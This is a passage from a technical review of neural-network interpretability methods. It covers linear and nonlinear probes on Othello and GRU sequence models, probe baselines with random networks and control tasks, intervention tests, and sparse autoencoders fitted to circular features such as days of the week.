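Suppose the activations store $m$ and $t$ along separate directions, and the two are independent and evenly balanced. Their product $c$ is then uncorrelated with every weighted sum of $m$ and $t$, so a linear probe predicts the colour no better than chance, even though $m$ and $t$ together determine it. This is parity on two bits, the function that stopped greedy tree growth at the root. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product easily.

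The reported errors fit this account. Li and colleagues point out that whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves played. A probe that identified every occupied square correctly but assigned disc colours at random would be wrong on half of the 47% of squares that are not empty, or 23.5% of all squares. The linear probes' error rates were only slightly lower.

The linear probe's failure therefore also depended on the mix of inputs. When Black is about to move, "black" and "mine" are the same label, so a linear probe trained only on those positions should classify black and white almost perfectly. The same probe would swap the two colours in positions where White is about to move.

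A probe's accuracy doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads, so both groups also edited the activations. Li and colleagues adjusted them by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe reported one disc as having the opposite colour. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to them. Both groups then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The average number of errors per position was 0.12 with gradient descent and 0.10 with addition, compared with 2.72 with no edit.

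*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a nonlinear probe might compute the board itself rather than read it from the network. That is unlikely here, because the edits succeeded and the nonlinear probe scored poorly on the random network.

Nanda and colleagues also found parts of the mechanism. Some attention heads, which move information between positions in the sequence, attend only to every other move, and so separate one player's moves from the other's. Their account is still incomplete. From about the middle of the game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probe first reads the whole board correctly. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough to find legal moves once few squares are empty.

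### Sequences stored by size

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) studied an even simpler task. A network reads a random sequence of up to nine tokens, drawn from a set of 30, and must then repeat it. The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read one token at a time and keep everything they have read in a single vector, the hidden state. Network size here means the number of coordinates in that vector.

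Csordás and colleagues first guessed that each position in the sequence has its own linear subspace of the hidden state. They tested this with a version of distributed alignment search (DAS) that learns a rotation of the hidden state and assigns each rotated coordinate to at most one position. Suppose the base sequence is k d m c and the source sequence is b r a t. If the guess is right, copying the coordinates for positions 1 and 3 from source to base should make the network output b d a c. This worked every time at size 1,024 and never at sizes 48 and 64.

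They next guessed that the network stores pairs of neighbouring tokens. A GRU receives each token it outputs as its next input, so it could look up the pair that begins with that token and output the second token. A linear search for pairs succeeded in the mid-sized networks but still failed in the two smallest.

| Size of hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
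| Sequences repeated correctly | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear search, single tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear search, pairs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Magnitude-based intervention | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Linear probe | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary nonlinear probe | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
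| Purpose-built probe | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The idea for the magnitude-based intervention came from inspecting the gates, which control how much a new token can change each coordinate. At size 1,024, the gates for individual coordinates closed sharply at different times, so each position had its own coordinates. At size 64, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each later token was stored in the same coordinates at a smaller magnitude.

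Csordás and colleagues built a toy model of this scheme. Each token has one direction, whatever its position, and each position has a scale 0.4 times the previous one:

$$h = x_1 + 0.4\,x_2 + 0.16\,x_3 + \dots$$

If the token directions are perpendicular and equally long, the sequence c a c gives 1.16 units of c and 0.4 of a. The largest component is c, so the network outputs c and subtracts one unit of it. That leaves 0.16 of c and 0.4 of a, so the network outputs a next, and subtracting 0.4 of a leaves only c. The method works because the later scales add up to less than 0.67, so they cannot outweigh the first. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

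An example with two tokens, a and c, and two positions shows why a linear probe fails on this encoding. The amount of c in the hidden state is 0 for the sequence aa, 0.4 for ac, 1 for ca and 1.4 for cc. The amount of a is always 1.4 minus the amount of c, so it gives the probe no further information. A linear probe that tests whether the second token is c can only apply a single threshold to the amount of c, so its answer can change at most once as that amount rises. The correct answer changes three times, from no to yes to no to yes.

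The magnitude-based intervention replaces a token in a trained GRU by adding the difference between learned vectors for the new and old tokens, multiplied by a scale that depends on the position. It succeeded 83% of the time at size 48 and 87% at size 64. When Csordás and colleagues switched off the exponential change in scale and fixed the linear part, accuracy was only 21%. The intervention also scores 94% at size 1,024, where the linear search is perfect, so a high score does not by itself show that a network stores tokens by magnitude. The evidence that the small networks do so also includes the pattern of their gates and the failure of the linear searches.

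Those failures could reflect estimation error rather than misfit if the search doesn't work on small networks. To check this, Csordás and colleagues trained control GRUs that receive only blank tokens while producing their output, and so cannot peel off layers. At size 64, the search for pairs scored 0.95 on these networks, although the search for single tokens scored only 0.37. The pair search is a sufficient test, because a network that keeps single tokens in separate subspaces would also pass it. At size 48, both searches failed on the control network, but that network also did not learn the task well, so the control can't show whether the searches work at that size.

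### What a failed linear probe supports

A linear probe measures how much a particular kind of reader can get out of the activations. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this idea exact. They start from a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, each of which turns an observation $x$ into a probability distribution over the values of $Y$. The uncertainty that remains for the best predictor in the family is

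$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big]$$

The usable information is the amount by which seeing $X$ reduces this uncertainty:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the uncertainty of the best predictor that does not see $X$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this is the mutual information of standard information theory. If it contains only linear predictors with Gaussian noise of fixed variance, it equals R squared multiplied by the variance of $Y$.

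Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. In the standard theory, it carries as much information as the original text, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For a reader with limited computing power, it carries almost none until someone decrypts it. Computation can therefore create usable information, although it cannot create mutual information. In the idealised Othello example, a linear reader gets 0 bits about a disc's colour from $m$ and $t$, while a reader that can multiply them gets the full bit.

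A failed linear probe is therefore evidence that linear readouts of that layer give little usable information about that variable on those inputs. The layer may still contain the information, and later layers may still be able to use it. For example, the GRU's output stage recovers sequences from a hidden state on which a linear probe scores 0.01.

Even the narrower claim requires enough data. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, consider an auditor who probes a language model for gender information when only a fraction $\alpha$ of the texts contains any. Below a threshold of about

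$$\alpha^* \approx \frac{2.05\,(z_{1-\delta}+z_{1-\gamma})}{s\sqrt{n}}$$

the test cannot reliably tell the probe's output from chance. Here $n$ is the number of texts, $s$ is the distance between the two groups' activations in standard deviations, $\delta$ is the accepted rate of false alarms, $\gamma$ is the accepted rate of misses, and $z$ denotes quantiles of the normal distribution. With 100 texts, a separation of 2, 5% false alarms and 20% misses, the threshold is about 25%. Below it, Hai and Li argue, the honest report is "underpowered," not "unbiased."

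A low probe score can also reflect the inputs. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies and probed them for the total statistical weight of those studies. On a new mix of inputs, the probe's R squared fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The highest R squared achievable from the full input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, so most of the drop came from the data, not from a worse representation.

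Finally, a linear probe can miss a variable that the network stores linearly. Networks may pack more concepts into a layer than it has dimensions, with each concept adding its own direction to the activations. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) estimate that recovering a million such concepts, with 100 active at a time, takes about 920 dimensions with nonlinear methods and 20,000 with linear ones. These estimates are rough because they come from scaling formulas with the constants left out, but a typical layer with 4,096 dimensions lies well between them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) also distinguishes linear storage from linear access and proves a gap between linear and nonlinear decoding.

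### How the misfits came to light

In both cases, the network succeeded at a task that the linear account could not explain. This evidence was decisive for the GRUs, because the hidden state is the only route from the input sequence to the output. A network that repeats 97% of random sequences must therefore store them there. The Othello evidence was weaker, because a network might predict legal moves without tracking every disc, as it perhaps does late in the game. When a task does not depend on the variable at all, good performance is not evidence that a probe has missed it.

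In Othello, the nonlinear probe showed that the board was represented, but it made the representation look more complicated than it was. Nanda and colleagues kept using linear probes and changed the variable they were looking for. For the GRUs, an ordinary nonlinear probe would have been misleading, because it scored 0.04 at size 64 and seemed to confirm that the sequence was absent. Csordás and colleagues kept the variable and moved to a different class of explanations, which they found by looking at the gates. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical study, holds that the failure of all attempted probes is strong but defeasible evidence that information is absent. That evidence was defeated at size 64, where the purpose-built probe recovered the sequence.

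There is no sharp line between changing the variable and changing the class. In the toy model, a linear probe could read the total amount of each token perfectly. A researcher who probed for "occurrences of c, weighted by 0.4 for each step into the sequence" would have called the representation linear. Nanda and colleagues make a similar point: a neuron that stores the square of a distance represents distance squared linearly but distance nonlinearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that any claim of linear representation should name the model, the layer, the exact feature and the distribution of inputs.

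### Nonlinear encoding in language models

When a linear probe performs poorly on a language model, researchers now often try a small nonlinear one, but they usually gain little. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) compared the two at 19 layers in audio-language models. The nonlinear probe scored between 4.1 percentage points lower and 0.4 higher than the linear one, and was worse on average. *PoolBench* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes also fail on most of the concepts that linear probes fail on in Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical question answering, found that a nonlinear probe was slightly better at predicting whether an answer was correct, scoring 0.734 compared with 0.720 for a linear probe, where 0.5 is chance.

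These results are evidence against nonlinear codes that a small general-purpose probe can learn, but they are weaker evidence against codes like the GRU's, where the same check would have raised the score only from 0.01 to 0.04.

Other work has looked for information in magnitudes. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) trained probes on only the length of the activation vector and found that they performed close to chance, while rescaling every vector to the same length barely reduced the accuracy of linear probes. For the concepts tested, these results rule out storage in the overall length. The tests would not detect an onion representation, because rescaling the whole vector preserves the ratios between the onion's layers. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) examined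 attention heads that might encode a token's position in the size of their outputs, and found a smooth two-dimensional curve instead.

Csordás and colleagues suspected that transformers and state-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks, could also learn onion representations, but did not test this. *Retrievit* (2026) found that state-space models arrange their representations of positions along a spiral. This code is curved but does not store information by magnitude. Lee and colleagues list other curved codes in language models, including circles for the days of the week. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) says it is "almost certainly false" that transformer language models encode every feature as a linear direction, but accepts that directions approximate many features well.

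*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) is the most direct search for information that linear readers miss. Nadaf tested six language models on 12 tasks, such as giving a word's antonym. For each task, Nadaf averaged the change in activations that worked examples produce, then added this average to runs without examples. Nadaf also looked for the right answer at each layer with the logit lens, which applies the model's own final output step to earlier layers and has no trained parameters. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, adding the average made the model perform the task, but the logit lens did not recover the answer at any layer. A trained nonlinear probe recovered it in five of these ten cases, and no decoder that Nadaf tried recovered it in the other five.

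The five recoveries do not establish nonlinear encoding. Unlike the lens, the probe was both trained and nonlinear, so a trained linear probe might have recovered some of the same answers. The five failures are also ambiguous, because Nadaf applied the lens to runs without the added vector, and in those runs the model may not yet have computed the answer.

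## Linear probes that succeed on random features

In the Othello and GRU studies, a linear probe missed a variable that the network represented. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and conclude from a probe's high score that the network has learned a variable when it has not. A linear function of the activations can predict a variable accurately even though training never taught the network to represent it. In that case, the hypothesis class contains an explanation that fits, and the reported score is correct.

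### Perfect fits to arbitrary labels

A linear probe on activations with $d$ dimensions has $d$ weights and an offset, which makes $d+1$ adjustable numbers. To reproduce the label $y_i$ of every training example $x_i$, it must solve one equation per example:

$$w\cdot x_i + b = y_i$$

A linear probe on $d$-dimensional activations can fit any labels on up to $d+1$ examples in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on). For example, a probe trained on 200 prompts in a layer with 4,096 dimensions has 200 equations and 4,097 unknowns (4,096 weights and a bias), so it can fit the training set perfectly even if a coin toss decided every label. With coin-toss labels, a perfect linear classifier remains more likely than not to exist until the training set reaches 8,194 examples, twice the number of unknowns.

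Probing studies often work in this range. *RAPTOR* (2026) checked small training sets from six datasets at each of 28 layers, and a linear classifier separated the two classes without error in 152 of the 168 cases.

Testing on held-out data reveals when a probe has only memorized its training labels. For example, a probe trained to predict coin tosses gets only about half of new tosses right. High held-out accuracy therefore shows that the variable and the activations are related, but the relation may come from the input rather than from the model's training.

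### Why random features are enough

A random feature is a fixed function of the input whose parameters someone drew at random, such as the cosine of a random weighted sum of pixels. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, use a classical result about such features to show that a wide enough layer of them allows an accurate linear readout of many variables. Write $\psi_\omega(x)$ for the feature with parameters $\omega$, and suppose the variable $z$ is a weighted average over all possible features:

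$$z(x) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)\big]$$

A layer with $d$ random features is a sample of size $d$ from this average. A probe that gives the $i$-th feature the weight $\beta(\omega_i)/d$ computes the sample mean, whose expected squared error is at most

$$\frac{K^2R^2}{d}$$

where $K$ is the largest value a feature can take and $R^2$ is the average of $\beta(\omega)^2$. With $K=1$ and $R^2=10$, a layer of 1,000 features brings the error down to 0.01. The bound holds for every input, so it covers held-out data too.

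The result shows that a good readout exists, but it doesn't guarantee that a probe will find it from a few hundred examples. For a complicated variable, $R$ can also be so large that no practical width is enough. The Othello network with random weights is an intermediate case, since linear probes on it did much better than always answering "empty" but far worse than probes on the trained network with suitable labels.

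### A stricter standard than decodability

Kutluozen and colleagues define a stronger property than linear decodability. A network's activations $f(x)$ form a linear world model of a set of variables $z$ if

$$f(x) = W\tilde{z}(x) + \mu + \varepsilon(x), \qquad \mathbb{E}\|\varepsilon(x)\|^2 \le \sigma^2\,\|W\|_F^2$$

with a small $\sigma^2$. Here $\tilde{z}$ is the set of variables, rescaled to have unit variance and no correlation with one another, $\mu$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever in the activations is uncorrelated with the variables. The sum of squared entries of $W$, written $\|W\|_F^2$, is the variance that the variables account for. A probe needs only one direction from which it can read each variable, however faint. In a linear world model, the variables must account for most of the variation in the activations.

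They propose three diagnostics for this property. One of them, reverse predictivity, measures how well the variables predict the activations, whereas an ordinary probe predicts the variables from the activations. Suppose two independent variables with unit variance occupy two coordinates of a layer, and 998 other coordinates vary just as much for unrelated reasons. An ordinary probe predicts both variables with an R squared of 1, but the reverse R squared is only 0.002, because the variables explain the variance in just 2 of the 1,000 coordinates.

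Reverse R squared also has a ceiling. A linear function of $r$ independent variables can account for no more of the activations' variance than the $r$ leading principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Dividing reverse R squared by this ceiling makes networks easier to compare.

Spectral concentration uses only those $r$ leading components, rescales them to equal variance, and measures how much of that variance is linear in the variables. The transfer test trains an ordinary probe under one condition and evaluates it under another.

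### A simulation with known variables

Kutluozen and colleagues tested the diagnostics on networks whose inputs were 256 random cosine features of two variables, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They compared networks with random weights to networks trained to output the two variables through a linear readout. Some of the training runs used weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For the transfer test, they fitted the probe to points near the centre of the square and evaluated it on points further out. The results below are for networks of width 1,024.

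| Network | Probe R squared | Reverse R squared | Spectral concentration | Transfer R squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.78 | Close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Random weights | About 1 | About 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The ordinary probe was already nearly perfect on random networks about 100 units wide. Reverse predictivity separated trained from random networks at every width, but the other two diagnostics became less useful as width grew. In random networks, spectral concentration rose from 0.16 at width 4 to 0.71 at width 1,024.

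The random network's reverse R squared levels off near 0.2, although the theory predicts that it will fall towards zero if the unrelated variation keeps growing. Kutluozen and colleagues attribute this to the networks' finite width. The inputs may also contribute, because a linear function of the two variables already explains 25% of the variance in the 256 cosines.

Both trained networks output the variables perfectly, so the difference between 0.99 and 0.78 does not reflect whether a network learned them. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that weight decay causes the difference. Reading a variable from a direction with little variance requires large readout weights, so a penalty on those weights pushes the variables into directions with more variance. Reverse predictivity therefore measures how much of the representation a set of variables occupies.

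### Pretrained vision models

For a test on real models, Kutluozen and colleagues drew 20,000 cartoon scenes of four people and two animals, half in an underwater style and half in a Western style. They probed for the figures' 12 position coordinates and compared each pretrained model with a copy that had random weights. The table lists the pretrained model's score first, then the random copy's. The transfer column shows the correlation between predicted and true positions when a probe is trained on one style and tested on the other.

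| Model | Probe R squared | Reverse R squared | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Transfer correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B/16 | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

DINOv3 and CLIP are transformers, and ResNet-50 is an older convolutional network. A probe recovers the positions slightly better from a ResNet-50 with random weights than from the pretrained one. Kutluozen and colleagues exclude ResNet-50 from their counts because its normalisation layers complicate the comparison with random weights. Pretraining raised reverse R squared by 0.145 to 0.235 in all six transformers they tested.

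The gap in ordinary probe scores depends partly on how the researcher tunes the probe. These probes use ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. With a fixed penalty, the random copy of DINOv3-B/16 scored 0.33, half its score with a penalty chosen by cross-validation.

A linear probe on the raw pixels, with each image shrunk to a 32×32 grid, predicts the positions with an R squared of 0.995, higher than a probe on any of the networks. The pixels also reach 0.42 of their ceiling on reverse predictivity, more than DINOv3-B/16 does in the table. So the positions were linearly readable before any network processed the images, and a random copy may be a weak baseline because it discards some of the information in the input.

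On simpler images, random networks can outscore pretrained ones. With dSprites, a dataset of single shapes on a plain background, reverse R squared was 0.09 for the pretrained DINOv3-B/16 and 0.61 for its random copies. Position and size account for much of the variation in such pictures, so a network whose features stay close to its input scores well without having learned anything. Across three datasets of this kind, coding the variables differently changed which network scored higher in two of six comparisons. The result was clearer on photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes, where pretrained models reached 0.28 to 0.36 of their ceiling and random copies reached 0.07 to 0.11.

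A low score rules out a linear world model, but the representation may still be faithful. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their diagnostics are linear, so a variable stored along a curve also scores low. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, $z$ and $5z^2$, with $z$ uniform between −1 and 1. The activations depend only on $z$, and an ordinary probe recovers it perfectly from the first coordinate. But the second coordinate has most of the variance and is uncorrelated with $z$, so the reverse R squared is only 0.13.

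### Control tasks

An older remedy measures the probe's capacity to memorise labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag wherever the word occurred. These labels have no grammatical pattern, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

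On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. This probe's accuracy on real tags is poor evidence about ELMo, because the probe can memorise almost any labelling of the words. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points.

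A control task changes the labels but keeps the same network, so it cannot show whether the network learned anything. Hewitt and Liang also probed an encoder with random weights that received ELMo's trained word vectors. A linear probe on this encoder reached 96.3% accuracy with a selectivity of 20.6, and both figures would look respectable for a trained network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. The random encoder's representation does so only in the sense that its input vectors already carried the information.

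Hewitt and Liang present selectivity as a complement to comparisons with random networks, and the two work better together. A probe on ELMo's second layer is only 0.3 points more accurate than one on the random encoder, but its selectivity is 31.4. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the second layer depend less on recognising individual words.

Control accuracy also depends on the representation, since random word tags are easier to learn from activations that identify each word clearly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that queries a language model through trained prompts instead of adding a classifier. The method scored 74.5% on a control task, which would make it the least selective in the study, but a separate test there suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption in control tasks that success on random labels can come only from the probe.

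Comparing a probe's performance on a trained network and on a null network, which has random weights, helps show what training contributed. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) calls information decodable if a probe can read it, and emergent only if the probe does better on pretrained layers than on random ones. A probe can read some information even from random layers. In an experiment on spatial information in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a probe still reached an R squared of about 0.38 after the researchers randomised every transformer block and kept only the trained embeddings.

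### Decodable and used

Even a variable that a network learned during training may play no part in a given output. Joshi and colleagues point out that a probe measures an association, while a claim that the network uses a variable is about how the output changes when someone changes the activations. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this in *Pretty Linear Liars* for directions found by ordinary least squares, ridge regression and DAS, which picks a direction by its effect on the output.

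Their theory starts from the weight that a probe gives to each principal component of the activations:

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\text{var} + \lambda/n}$$

where $\text{cov}$ is the component's covariance with the variable, $\text{var}$ its variance, $n$ the number of examples and $\lambda$ the ridge penalty. Ordinary least squares sets $\lambda$ to zero. A component that hardly varies can then get a huge weight from a tiny covariance, even one due to chance. Ridge regression prevents this because the denominator cannot fall below $\lambda/n$.

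The researchers tested two networks, the first a small transformer that predicts symbols from a random process with three hidden states. The best prediction requires tracking the probability of each state, and the probes read these probabilities. The researchers then edited the activations to shift the probabilities and checked whether the predicted symbols changed accordingly. They probed the second network, Llama-2-7B, for the birth years of 8,000 people. In the activation for one person, they replaced the component along the probe's direction with its value for a second person, then checked whether the model's answer moved towards the second person's decade of birth.

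| Network | Method | Decoding error | Intervention error | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

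In both networks, the least-squares probe had the lowest decoding error, but intervening along its directions had almost no effect on the output. In Llama, the intervention error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The probe's decoding error there also rose from 0.05 on training examples to 0.38 on held-out ones, which was a sign of trouble. Held-out testing would have missed the problem in the small transformer, because the least-squares probe was still about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on new sequences.

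Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty by its intervention error, so the ridge results benefit from some selection. But they chose among only about a dozen probes, each fitted purely to decode the variable, so it is still informative that one came so close to the DAS direction. Both networks use the variable, since intervening along the ridge and DAS directions changes the output. The failed interventions therefore show only that the networks do not use the least-squares directions.

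A network can also use a variable that accounts for little of the variance in its activations. The ridge direction in Llama has a variance of 3.83, compared with 25,570 for the leading principal component. Low reverse predictivity is therefore weak evidence that a network ignores a variable.

Researchers often test whether a model uses the information a probe reads by removing the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether performance falls. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that, in networks that solve Sudoku and maze puzzles, removing the probe's direction had about as little effect as removing random directions. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why such a result is hard to interpret. If a layer stores the same bit in two coordinates and the probe reads the first, deleting that coordinate leaves the bit intact in the second. In every case Jiang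 checked, a new probe trained after the deletion recovered the original accuracy.

Jiang tested five kinds of network on two tasks, tracking the parity of a string of bits and tracking the combined effect of a series of permutations. Deleting one direction lowered performance by at most 4.9%. Jiang then kept deleting directions and refitting until no linear probe beat chance or the total reached 100 of the layer's 128 dimensions. Deleting this larger set removed 78% to 98% of the networks' advantage over chance in nine of the ten cases, while deleting equally many random directions removed less than 4%.

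In the remaining case, Mamba (a state-space model) on parity, the results varied widely between training runs. In one run, a new probe's accuracy fell to 51.4%, close to chance, after 23 deletions, but the network still solved the task. The network may not have needed the parity at that layer, or the parity may have survived in a form that no linear probe can read, as the stored sequences did in the small GRUs.

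## A sparse dictionary fitted to a circle

Unlike a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need a researcher to choose a variable, but it assumes that each variable it finds is a fixed direction, added in an amount that is never negative and usually zero. This works well for anything present to a greater or lesser degree, because a latent can represent the degree as a distance along its direction. It works badly for the day of the week, which returns to Monday after seven steps. If a network stores the day as an angle, the distance along any single direction can't keep increasing as the days advance.

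### Circles in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used SAEs to find such circles. They grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, three groups produced circles, one each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, all in calendar order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months.

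Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into two parts that are independent or that never occur together. A circle is irreducible by this definition. For any choice of axes, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the coordinates are not independent.

Engels and colleagues also checked whether the models use the circles. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. They then moved the starting day to another position on the circle and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer. GPT-2 has the same circles but correctly answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate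 with it.

### Tiling the circle

Suppose a variable can take any angle with equal probability, and the network stores it as a point on a circle of radius 1. An SAE has $n$ latents pointing in evenly spaced directions, and only the nearest one is active. Each latent then covers an arc that extends $a=\pi/n$ to either side of its direction. For a point at an angle $\varphi$ from that direction, the best activation is $\cos\varphi$, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\varphi$. The total variance is 1, so the unexplained share is the average of this error over the arc:

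$$\frac{1}{2a}\int_{-a}^{a}\sin^2\varphi\,d\varphi=\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\sin 2a}{2a}\right)$$

| Latents on the circle | 4 | 8 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, one latent active | 82% | 95% | 99.4% |
| Explained variance, two latents active | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average total activation, two latents active | 1.27 | 1.05 | 1.006 |

Once there are more than a few latents, doubling their number cuts the unexplained share to about a quarter of its previous value. With 24 latents the score is nearly perfect, but each latent is active on only one of the 24 arcs. Its activation varies by less than 1% there, so it detects one narrow range of angles. Adding latents narrows these ranges and raises the score, but it doesn't produce a latent that tracks the angle.

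If two neighbouring latents can be active together, the score is the same for any number of evenly spaced latents from three up. Any point between two neighbouring directions is a positive combination of them, so three latents already reconstruct the whole circle exactly. Training can still favour a larger number because the sparsity penalty usually increases with the total activation. For an exact reconstruction from two neighbours, this total averages $\tan(a)/a$, which falls towards 1 as the latents move closer together.

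Explained variance measures how well the dictionary reproduces the activation vector, and the residual risk there is low or zero. The misfit concerns the further claim that each latent is one of the network's variables, which explained variance doesn't measure.

### Latents used up by curved features

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle and obtained tilings like these. The loss kept falling slightly as latents were added, until there were dozens on the circle. On some higher-dimensional spheres, it was still falling at 10,000 latents. An SAE has a fixed number of latents, so those that tile a common curved feature are not available for rarer features.

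To see how serious this could become, Michaud and colleagues assume that the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that $n$ latents reduce the loss on a feature in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in step with the number of latents $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

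With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, roughly the value of $\beta$ they measured for spheres of six to eight dimensions, ten times as many latents find only five times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents all went to the curved one.

The best argument against this outcome also comes from their own experiments. When the points varied in distance from the centre as well as angle, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, which is four for a circle. This is probably because an ordinary latent fires when a weighted sum passes a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, a latent covers 26 degrees to either side at radius 1 and 63 degrees at radius 2, but never fires at radius 0.5. A narrow tile at one radius therefore does not work at another.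 According to Engels and colleagues, the circles in GPT-2 do vary in radius.

Dense tiling should also produce latents that point in almost the same direction. Neighbours in a ring of 24 have a cosine similarity of 0.97. Michaud and colleagues found few such pairs in SAEs trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. They examined the close pairs in one of these SAEs and found that one latent of each pair never fired. Close pairs were more common in a vision model, where they could simply be duplicates. They leave open whether real SAEs waste many latents in this way.

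### When a group of latents recovers the shape

A dictionary can represent a curved feature well even though no single latent does. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) say that an SAE captures a curve if a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on it. The group needs no more latents than there are dimensions in the flat space that contains the curve. They call the curve shattered if each latent covers its own stretch and few fire together, as in the ring with one active latent. They call it diluted if many overlapping latents fire on each input and no small group accounts for the curve.

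Bhalla and colleagues prove that three conditions guarantee capture for an idealised encoder. The reconstruction must be accurate, the dictionary must contain $k$ directions that span the $k$ dimensions of the curve, and every two directions in the dictionary must have a cosine similarity below $1/(2k-1)$ in absolute value. For a curve in a plane, that limit is 1/3. Neighbours in a ring of eight latents have a similarity of 0.71, so a dictionary that already tiles a circle fails the third condition.

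The theory was tested on mixtures of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, using SAEs that allow a fixed number of active latents per input. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents. The shapes shattered when fewer were allowed and became diluted when more were.

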